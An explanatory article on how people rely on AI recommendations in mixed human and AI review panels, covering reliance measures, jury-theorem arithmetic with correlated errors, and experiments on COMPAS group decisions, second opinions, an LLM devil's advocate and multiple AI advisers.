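# Human reliance on AI recommendations in mixed human and AI review panels

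## Mixed panels, measures of reliance and the arithmetic of votes

A mixed panel is a group that reaches one decision using judgments from people and at least one artificial intelligence (AI) system. Institutions have long used panels for questions they hesitate to leave to one person, such as whether a defendant is guilty, whether a journal should publish a paper, or whether a shadow on an X-ray calls for a biopsy. AI systems now match or beat trained people at some of these judgments, and hospitals, arbitrators and scientific conferences have begun to use them alongside human reviewers. Whether this improves decisions depends on how the people treat the AI's answer and whether they and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

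An AI can take part in a panel's decision as an adviser, a member or a drafter. An adviser gives a recommendation to the people who decide but has no vote. For example, a scholarship committee might see a computed score beside each application before it votes. A member supplies a judgment that counts as one of the panel's own, as when a teacher and a program each mark an exam essay and a second teacher steps in if the marks differ. A drafter writes the analysis or the decision, which a person then revises and signs, as when a complaints officer opens a customer's file and finds a reply already written.

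A program can fill two of these roles at once. If the teacher sees the program's mark before settling on her own, the program has a vote and also some influence over hers. The complaints officer may never form a separate view, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of the decision was the officer's.

### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually measure how far people rely on an AI by having them answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Psychologists developed this design, the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates the surge in AI studies using it to around 2020. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a before-and-after design.

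The alternative is to show the case and the advice together, as much office software does. Nobody then knows what the person would have answered alone, so a match with the AI could be due to persuasion or coincidence. But the before-and-after design could understate reliance in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start, because committing to a first answer may make people less willing to change it.

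Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compute an agreement rate and a switch rate from the two answers. Over-reliance and under-reliance also require knowing which answer was right:

- Agreement rate: the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's.
- Switch rate: of the cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, the share in which the person moved to the AI's answer.
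- Over-reliance: of the cases in which the AI is wrong, the share in which the person follows it.
- Under-reliance: of the cases in which the AI is right, the share in which the person rejects it.

An organisation can measure agreement and switching from its own records, but measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires an answer key, which many real panels lack. The agreement rate is not an adequate substitute, as ten invented cases show. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, answer the same ten yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI, and their first answers are identical.

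| Cases | AI's advice | First answer (both) | Ana's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | right | right | right |
| 7–8 | right | wrong | right (switches) | wrong (stays) |
| 9–10 | wrong | right | right (stays) | wrong (switches) |

Ana and Ben each end up agreeing with the AI in eight cases out of ten, an agreement rate of 80%. Each disagreed with it at first in four cases and switched in two of those, a switch rate of 50%. Yet Ana ends with ten right answers and Ben with six, two fewer than he had before he saw any advice. Ben followed the AI in both cases where it was wrong, an over-reliance of 100%, and rejected it in two of the eight cases where it was right, an under-reliance of 25%. Ana's over-reliance and under-reliance are both zero.

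Real data can mislead in the same way. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. About two in three of those overrides rejected correct advice (20.8 percentage points, against 9.7 for wrong advice), so the override rate alone is not evidence of healthy scepticism. Varying the amount of detail and explanation that came with the advice changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. The share of sound responses (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) still rose from 61.8% with the barest advice to 66.9% with the fullest, because the AI was usually right and people followed it more.

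A person who never looks at the AI's advice can still appear to over-rely on it, because the two will sometimes give the same wrong answer. If a person is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, ignores the advice entirely, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, that person will show an over-reliance of 25%. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and measuring how often the person switches when the AI is right and how often the person keeps their own answer when it is wrong. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 10 of their 22 experiments take this approach.

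Papers also use different denominators. The appendix to the same review divides cases of over-reliance by all cases of first disagreement, which would put Ben at 50% instead of 100%. Two papers can therefore report different rates under the same name even if their participants behaved the same way.

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure divided by the gap between that figure and the person's first estimate. Someone who first puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of one half.

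### Why people follow, and why they refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: people overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they act on wrong advice. The causes it lists include a preference for mental shortcuts and a belief that the machine's judgment is better than one's own. It also finds evidence of the bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

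Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared it with automation bias among people at West Point, the United States military academy, and in the general public. The study counted rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion and following incorrect advice as automation bias. Aversion was far more common in both samples, at 45.1% against 9.0% for automation bias in one and 44.4% against 3.9% in the other.

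That coding counts rejected advice as aversion too readily, and the paper describes its measure as narrow. A person who rejects correct advice may have nothing against machines. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that people commonly overvalue their own estimates and undervalue other people's too. To isolate aversion to machines, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same advice and tell only one that it came from a machine.

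Whatever the motive, reluctance to switch is widespread. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was correct, they adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. When their first answer was correct and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 80%. People were only somewhat more likely to switch when the advice was correct, and they mostly kept their first answer. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, this caused more errors than it prevented.

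On a panel, people also react to one another. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, going along with others because one thinks they are probably right, from normative conformity, going along to avoid standing apart. The classic demonstration is Solomon Asch's line experiment, in which one real participant sat among six to eight actors and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on certain trials the actors all gave the same wrong one. *The power of social influence*, a replication, reports that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those trials on average, and that a later analysis of 44 close replications found 25%.

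Textbooks tend to present these results as evidence that people give in to the group. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that about 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent, even though roughly three-quarters of the participants gave in at least once. It also argues that fear of disapproval may not explain every wrong answer, since the odd task may have led some participants to think that the others had seen something they had missed. Both pressures can operate in a mixed panel. A reviewer may adopt the AI's view because the AI has a good record, and a colleague may then adopt it because the AI and the first reviewer already agree.

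### Three votes

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If voters choose independently and each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, then a majority of a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

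For three members the calculation is short. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1−p), because any one of the three could be the member who errs. The sum is the probability that the majority is right:

m(p) = 3p² − 2p³

In this example, which uses invented accuracies, three independent people are each right 75% of the time. Their majority is right with probability m(0.75), or 84.4%. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, replaces one of them. The two remaining people are both right in 56.25% of cases, and the AI's vote then changes nothing. They split in 37.5% of cases, and the AI decides those correctly 80% of the time. The mixed panel's majority is therefore right in 86.3% of cases.

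A panel can get the same result with less labour. Berger and colleagues study a procedure in which one person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides only if they differ. A third vote can never overturn two that agree, so this is a majority vote without the unnecessary third readings. Their formula gives the same 86.3% for these accuracies.

The gain depends on the AI being only somewhat better than the people. A majority vote of two such people and an AI is more accurate than the AI alone when the AI is right less than 90% of the time. Above that level, the two people outvote the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so if accuracy were the only concern, it would be better to let the AI decide alone.

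### When members copy the same AI

Next, keep the three people and make the AI an adviser. Before voting, each person copies the AI's answer with probability d and otherwise relies on private judgment. When the AI is right, a person votes correctly either by copying or by being right unaided, with probability d + 0.75(1−d). When the AI is wrong, only a person who does not copy can be right, with probability 0.75(1−d). The AI is right in 80% of cases, so the panel's accuracy is

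0.8·m(d + 0.75(1−d)) + 0.2·m(0.75(1−d)).

At d = 0.2 this comes to 84.6%, slightly better than three people with no AI. At d = 0.5 it is 82.9%, which is worse. The best value is about 84.7%, when people copy the AI roughly one time in eight, and the benefit disappears once they copy it much more than a quarter of the time.

The panel's accuracy falls at d = 0.5 even though every individual on it has improved. Someone who copies an 80% accurate AI half the time is right in 77.5% of cases instead of 75%. But copying also makes the members' errors correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so two correct votes are less likely to outvote one member's error. The table separates the panel's mistakes by whether the AI was right.

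| Illustrative panel | Right overall | Panel wrong when the AI is right | Panel wrong when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 84.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Two people and an independent AI | 86.3% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| Three people who copy with d = 0.2 | 84.6% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| Three people who copy with d = 0.5 | 82.9% | 4.3% | 68.4% |
| One person and two identical AIs | 80.0% | 0% | 100% |

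For the panels that use an AI, the last two columns show the panel's own under-reliance and over-reliance. Heavy copying nearly eliminates under-reliance, so a manager who checked only the cases the AI got right would think it worked very well.

Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong introduced the copying model in 1989, with each voter following a human "opinion leader", rather than an AI, with some fixed probability. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. Copying half the time therefore produces a correlation of 0.25, or about 0.23 in the example above, where the AI is slightly more accurate than the people. A correlation that small is enough to cancel the benefit of the advice.

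Adding people does not always help either. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, a very large group approaches certainty only if each voter's probability of copying the leader stays below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is a voter's chance of being right without copying. For people who are right 75% of the time, that limit is one third. Above the limit, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right when the leader is wrong. A bigger panel is then more likely to repeat the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy tends towards the leader's 80%.

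Copying also makes unanimous votes more common but less reliable. Three independent people in the example agree in about 44% of cases, and when they agree they are right 96.4% of the time. With d = 0.5, they agree in about 60% of cases and are right in 91.6% of those. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) observe in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, so nobody can detect this drop in reliability from the votes alone.

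The extreme case is a panel of one person and two identical AIs. The AIs always agree and their two votes are a majority, so the panel is right exactly as often as the AI, 80% of the time. The person's vote never matters, however accurate the person is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves more generally that as the correlation between equally accurate members' errors approaches one, a committee of any fixed size performs like a single member, whatever number of votes it requires. Models from different companies make some of the same errors, so two of them are worth less than two independent votes.

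All of these figures rest on the assumptions that each question has two answers and that a member's accuracy is the same on every case. They also require people's own errors to be independent of one another and of the AI's. Finally, each person's decision whether to copy the AI must not depend on the others' decisions or on whether the AI is right on that case.

The assumption of blind copying is too pessimistic. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. With those rates in place of blind copying, the three-person panel's accuracy is 87.1%, higher than that of any panel in the table, so even a modest ability to tell good advice from bad helps considerably when three people vote.

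The assumption of independent errors is too optimistic. People who look at the same file share its misleading details, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a secret ballot does not remove this kind of correlation. Berger and colleagues' data show a direct sign of such correlation between people and AI. When the first person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had seen no AI advice sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The two figures would be about equal if people and AI erred independently, but the second person tended to err on the same cases as the AI. The 86.3% for two people and an AI is therefore probably too high for a real panel with the same individual accuracies. Separate judgment with a human tie-breaker still beat one person with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between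 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

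## Groups that judged reoffending risk with an algorithm's help

The calculations so far assume that panel members vote without talking to one another. Most real panels discuss a case first, and discussion could expose an AI's mistake or spread it. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared people working alone with people working in small groups, all using the same AI.

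Participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. They read eight facts about a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, including age, race, past offences and current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that Florida, New York, California and other US states have used. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and the experiment treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The dataset records whether each defendant reoffended, so the researchers could check the predictions.

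The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They began with eight practice cases and learned the true outcome after each. COMPAS got 62.5% of these right and the average participant got 63.1%, so most people had little reason to think the program judged better than they did. They then judged six more cases without feedback. People in groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer before moving on. The researchers formed groups of three, but dropouts left 43 of the 92 groups with two members. Another 93 people worked alone, 22 of them because the group they were meant to join never formed.

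| | 93 individuals | 92 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Some of the agreement must be coincidence, because people in a pilot who judged the same profiles without COMPAS still matched its prediction 42.3% of the time, though this is well below both agreement rates in the table. The people in the pilot were right in 47.5% of cases, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

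### Why accuracy barely moved

Groups followed COMPAS more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Whether that helps depends on how often it is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance, then

accuracy = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O).

COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the 30 profiles from which the researchers drew the six cases. The groups' under-reliance was 13 points lower than the individuals', which adds 7.4 points to accuracy (0.567 × 13). Their over-reliance was 15 points higher, which subtracts 6.5 points (0.433 × 15) and leaves a net gain of about one point. The measured gain was 2.5 points. It differs from the calculated gain partly because each group or individual saw a random selection of the profiles. A gain of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

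With these shifts, groups would do better than individuals only if the AI were right more than about 54% of the time, and COMPAS was only just above that. If groups reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would beat individuals by about seven points, but with one that was right 45% of the time, they would do more than two points worse. The experiment therefore does not show whether groups in general use AI advice better than individuals do.

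The experiment suggests that discussion did not make people better at telling when to follow COMPAS. Individuals followed it in 63% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of ten points. For groups, the figures were 76% and 68%, a gap of eight points. Someone who always followed COMPAS would have been right in 56.7% of cases, about one point less than the groups. No groups worked without COMPAS, so the experiment cannot show whether it made their judgments more accurate than discussion alone would have.

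Combining several people's votes doesn't explain the extra reliance either. If three people each independently followed wrong advice 53% of the time, their majority would follow it 54.5% of the time, compared with the 68% observed. Something in the discussion must have made people more likely to follow the algorithm.

### How the AI entered the discussion

Judging from the chat logs, this seems to have happened in two ways. First, groups often started their discussion from the COMPAS prediction. An automated "risk analysis bot" opened every chat by posting it, and in many groups the first human message agreed or disagreed with it. Some members later reposted the prediction to remind the others. Others cited it to support a view they had argued from the defendant's record. People working alone had also seen the prediction before forming a view, so starting from it can explain the difference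 between groups and individuals only if discussion strengthened its effect. Chiang and colleagues leave open whether it did.

The AI also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car would probably reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then agreed to go with what the others thought. This looks more like a wish to finish than a judgment that COMPAS was right. The rules encouraged this, because a group could not continue until everyone chose the same answer, and a group of two had no majority to settle a dispute.

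Using an AI to break ties can make a panel more accurate, as it did in the previous section's example. But that AI was right 80% of the time, and the two people had voted without seeing its answer. In the chatroom, COMPAS could influence each member's opinion before it settled their disagreement, so its prediction could count twice.

Groups sometimes overruled the AI. In one chat, a member began by writing that the defendant had one prior offence, that the case "could go either way" and that the AI predicted reoffending. A second member objected that this was only a second offence and that the first had been committed as a juvenile, and the other two agreed. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups defer to the AI when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member is confident that it is wrong. The logs are consistent with this, but the published examples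 do not show how often groups did either, and some groups never mentioned the AI.

### Confidence, race and credit

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. People working alone were much less confident when they disagreed with COMPAS than when they agreed with it, but people in groups were not. Confidence differed significantly between groups and individuals only when they rejected wrong advice, averaging 4.09 in groups and 3.81 among individuals. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups' confidence may be better calibrated. Selection could also explain the difference, because groups rejected only 32% of wrong predictions, against 47% for individuals. If groups rejected them mainly when a member felt sure, their average confidence would be higher even if discussion had improved nobody's judgment.

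Among defendants in the selected profiles who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that 44.4% of the Black defendants and 11.1% of the white defendants would. Individuals using COMPAS were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points lower than for white defendants. Groups using it were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap narrowed mostly because groups were more accurate than individuals about Black defendants, but also because they were nearly four points less accurate about white defendants.

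This is encouraging but weak evidence that groups are fairer. Of the three main fairness measures, only the accuracy gap differed significantly between groups and individuals (p = 0.028), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. Groups still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 12 points for groups and 19 for individuals, but that improvement was not significant.

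At the end, the researchers revealed the outcomes and asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision. After correct decisions, people who had worked in groups gave themselves less credit and the AI more than individuals did, even after adjusting for the larger number of parties sharing it. After wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in the share of blame they gave the AI, so there was no sign that groups followed the AI in order to have something to blame.

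The researchers also looked at whether groups whose members had different outlooks were less prone to over-reliance. Before the main experiment, each participant judged eight nearly identical profiles that differed in race and in the seriousness of the charge, which showed how much those two facts swayed them. The 13 groups whose members differed most on this measure agreed with COMPAS in 60% of cases, the same as individuals, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were no more accurate. When shown two defendants identical except for race, these 13 groups also tended to rate the Black defendant as the lower risk, but each group saw only one such pair, so the average reflects a net difference of three groups.

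### Would experts with a better AI do the same?

The participants were anonymous strangers without training in criminal justice, and they met once. They earned $1.30 for the two stages plus 40 cents for each correct answer on the last six cases, and no defendant's liberty depended on their decisions. A parole board that has to defend its decisions might examine the advice more carefully, but it might also be more cautious about departing from an official score.

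Expertise probably reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, without an explanation, over-reliance was 66.0% among tutors and 75.5% among online workers. Participants worked alone, so the comparison does not show whether a group of tutors would have followed the AI more than a single tutor would.

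The quality of the AI matters at least as much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking legal requirements for default judgments, which courts issue against parties who fail to respond to a lawsuit. People with AI assistance generally did better than either unassisted people or the AI alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and correct advice helped them more than wrong advice hurt them. Reviewers in that task can check the AI's answer against the legal requirement, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

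No one seems to have directly replicated the COMPAS experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study of groups is *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which observed a trivia tournament. Nine teams, formed from 23 experienced players, worked with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose a final answer.

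The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random from their two was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers. Teams switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped.

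These percentages are not comparable with the 68% over-reliance of the COMPAS groups, because that figure includes mistakes the groups would have made unaided. The accuracy gain is still much larger than any in the COMPAS experiment. The players knew the subject and could often recognise a right answer once they saw it. They also learned from experience which AIs to trust. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But when one of the AIs repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. No individuals played alone with the same AIs, so the tournament can't show whether discussion increases reliance on a strong AI, as it did with COMPAS.

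### Adding a second opinion

One possible remedy is to show people another opinion next to the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, which reports three experiments where people working alone judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. The second opinions came from other online workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answer.

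In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the researchers varied how often the second opinion agreed with the AI, from about 77% of reviews to 30%. At every level of agreement, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. Participants followed the AI less whenever the second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. Tsuchiya and Baba likewise found that a single dissenter reduces the influence of a panel of AIs.

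Accuracy did not change significantly, for the same reason as in the COMPAS experiment, although the shifts went in the opposite direction. With the second opinions that agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times out of four, these shifts lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. They would improve accuracy if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. A routine second opinion is therefore most useful with a poor AI, but an organisation that knows its AI is poor has better options than adding second opinions.

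In the second experiment (516 participants), some people were told that the second opinion came from another AI and others that it came from a person, but the opinions were drawn from the same set. Isolating algorithm aversion requires this sort of comparison, and the label did not significantly affect how much people relied on the main AI. In two of the four versions, participants were significantly less accurate than those who saw no second opinion.

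In the third experiment (336 participants), people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Nearly two-thirds of those with this option never used it, and under-reliance still rose across everyone who had it. The best result came from 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Their over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. People asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, so letting them choose may direct second opinions to the cases that need them. However, the result for the 31 people is weak evidence because the group was small and self-selected.

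A second human opinion made individuals rely on the AI less, while working in a group made the COMPAS participants rely on it more. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the film reviewers' second opinions were independent of the AI, whereas everyone in the chatroom had already read the prediction and the group had to reach agreement. No experiment has yet varied these two conditions separately, but a panel that wants its members to check the AI could at least have them record their views before seeing its answer.

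### An AI that argues against the AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues, who ran the COMPAS experiment, adopted that change when they tested a second remedy in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). They recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups and again predicted reoffending. Each member now made a prediction before seeing the AI's. After the discussion, the members voted again and the majority decided. A group of three could therefore settle a disagreement without the AI, but some groups lost a member and could still split evenly.

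The researchers trained a risk model for this experiment and deliberately excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten prior offences from its training data. On the cases that groups judged, the model was correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. It got 75% of the practice cases right, but those included no defendants from the excluded group, so participants had no warning of where it would fail.

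Some groups discussed the cases by themselves. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, acted as a devil's advocate, arguing the opposing side. It had four versions, which argued against either the risk model's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The versions that took part throughout checked each message for an argument in favour of the position they opposed, and replied only when they found one.

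Of the four versions, only the interactive advocate that argued against the risk model significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, at most about seven percentage points, and barely reached significance (p = 0.047). Because all four were compared with the same control group, one result at that level is weak evidence. None of them significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions, which was the problem they were meant to solve. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant the risk model had been trained on, but the groups most needed help with the other kinds.

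If an advocate always opposes the AI, its objections alone don't show whether the AI is wrong. Only the quality of its arguments can help, and this advocate had no information about the gap in the risk model's training. Chiang and colleagues suggest describing the training data to the advocate so that it could point out cases unlike those in the data. A current language model might also argue better. The GPT-3.5-turbo advocate's messages were sometimes repetitive or contained requests for information nobody had, and some groups started to ignore or make fun of it.

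Groups that used the successful version talked for longer and were the most accurate in the experiment, but their members rated their own performance lower than members in any other condition did. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. A committee that judged the tool by how members felt about their meetings might well drop the only version that worked.

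Later work has focused more on that experience than on accuracy. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. When a language model contributed its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and the participants' satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior could also send private messages to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe about speaking up. The experiment measured how people felt and how much they participated, so it does not show whether either version led to better decisions.

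## People advised by several AIs that agree or disagree

People can now get a second opinion on an AI's answer from another AI. Several AIs that agree seem more convincing than one, but they may all be making the same mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba ran an experiment with 348 online workers in Japan to study how people respond to advice from several AIs. Each participant worked alone, received advice from one, three or five AIs, and made the final decision.

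Participants judged 50 cases from one of three tasks. In the income task, they read a profile from US census data, including details such as education, occupation and weekly hours, and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The recidivism task used the same Florida records as the COMPAS experiment. In the dating task, participants saw how someone at a speed-dating event had rated a partner and predicted whether that person would want to meet the partner again. They answered each case before and after reading the AIs' predictions and explanations. Their first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

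### Equally accurate advisers with different opinions

Tsuchiya and Baba needed AI advisers that were equally accurate but still disagreed about individual cases. Otherwise, if three AIs helped people more than one did, the reason could be that one of the three was more accurate. The researchers used decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions. One tree might check a person's education and then their working hours, while another might start with marital status.

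The random forest, a standard method, trains many such trees, each on a random selection of the data and features. The researchers trained a forest on 500 cases for each task and then ran every tree on the 50 cases that participants would judge. They kept only the trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 (70%) right, which left between 30 and 36 trees per task. These trees did not all get the same cases wrong. Each participant received one, three or five trees at random from this pool and kept them throughout.

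GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three features that had influenced it most. The advice therefore read like a chatbot's, although much simpler programs had made the predictions. Every tree had the same score, so participants could not do better by finding and following the best adviser.

### One, three or five AIs

On the income task, people advised by three AIs were right in 73.7% of cases on average, compared with 70.6% for people advised by one. On the dating task, the median participant scored 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. Both differences were statistically significant. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the recidivism task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 participants, so the experiment may have been too small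 to detect a modest benefit from five.

These gains are small compared with what people could have gained by following the advice. Someone who always followed a single tree would have scored 70%, more than the median participant scored on the dating task with advice from three. If the trees' errors had been independent, the majority of three would have been right 78.4% of the time and the majority of five 83.7%. The real majorities were probably less accurate because the trees shared some errors, but people also often didn't follow the majority.

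Participants' final answers were significantly more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks when four of the five AIs agreed, but on none of them when the AIs split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after split advice to confusion and information overload. A simpler explanation is that a narrow majority contains little information.

### What a majority of AIs is worth

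Suppose that each AI is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If k AIs give one answer and m give the other, the odds that the larger side is right are

(0.7 / 0.3)^(k − m).

The chance that a majority of AIs is right depends only on its margin, meaning the number of AIs in the majority minus the number in the minority. A three-to-two majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one AI alone. Three AIs that all agree are right 92.7% of the time, and so is a four-to-one majority. The table compares these values with the switch rate, which here means how often people switched to the answer that most of the AIs gave.

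| AIs for and against | Majority right if errors are independent | Switch rate, income | Switch rate, recidivism | Switch rate, dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70.0% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 70.0% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 92.7% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Participants switched much more often when the AIs were unanimous, which is broadly what the formula recommends. However, any disagreement within a panel made them less willing to follow it. They followed a three-to-two majority less than a single AI, and a four-to-one majority less than three AIs that all agreed. Each panel size was shown to different participants, so small gaps between these rows mean little, but the pattern is the same on all three tasks. Giving less weight to a divided panel may even be sensible, because disagreement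 among the trees could indicate a hard case on which each tree is less accurate than usual.

The high values in the second column hold only if the AIs judge independently. Three AIs might, for example, repeat one shared answer in half of all cases, with that answer right 70% of the time, and judge independently in the other half. They would then agree in 68.5% of cases, up from 37%, but their unanimous answers would be right only 76% of the time.

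The trees in the experiment were likely to make the same errors because they were all trained on the same 500 cases and used the same few facts about each person. If someone earns a high salary but has the education and job of a typical low earner, most of the trees will probably get that person wrong. Training each tree on a different random selection of cases makes shared errors less frequent, but it doesn't add facts missing from the profile.

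### Following three AIs that agree

The next table covers the people who had three AIs and only the cases in which their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% | 57% |
| Income, split | 46% | 60% | 51% |
| Recidivism, unanimous | 54% | 42% | 53% |
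| Recidivism, split | 31% | 75% | 47% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| Dating, split | 37% | 65% | 48% |

Unanimous advice helped participants whose first answer was wrong and hurt those whose first answer was right. On the income task, participants gave up a correct answer 79% of the time when three AIs wrongly contradicted it, compared with 40% when only two did. Participants' final answers were correct slightly more often after they disagreed with a unanimous panel than with a split one, but the difference was significant only for the income task.

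Participants were poor at telling when a unanimous panel was wrong. On the income task, they followed unanimous panels 90% of the time when the panel was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. On the other two tasks, they followed wrong unanimous panels slightly more often than right ones, though these differences could be chance because individual participants varied a great deal. Participants seem to have responded mainly to how many AIs disagreed with them and much less to whether the explanations made sense.

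The final column also suggests that the trees' errors were far from independent. If the trees had erred independently of one another and of the participants, people who switched as readily as those on the income task would have ended up right in about 80% of their disagreements with a unanimous panel. The actual figure was 57%. A reviewer who treated three matching answers as 92.7% reliable would have been far too confident in the cases where the advice could change the decision.

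People's confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points when three AIs agreed and fell by about 0.2 when they split. On the income task, unanimous advice raised confidence without significantly improving accuracy.

### The effect of one dissenting AI

With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced the switch rate from 67% to 38% on the recidivism task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that systems show minority views so that people reconsider before following the majority.

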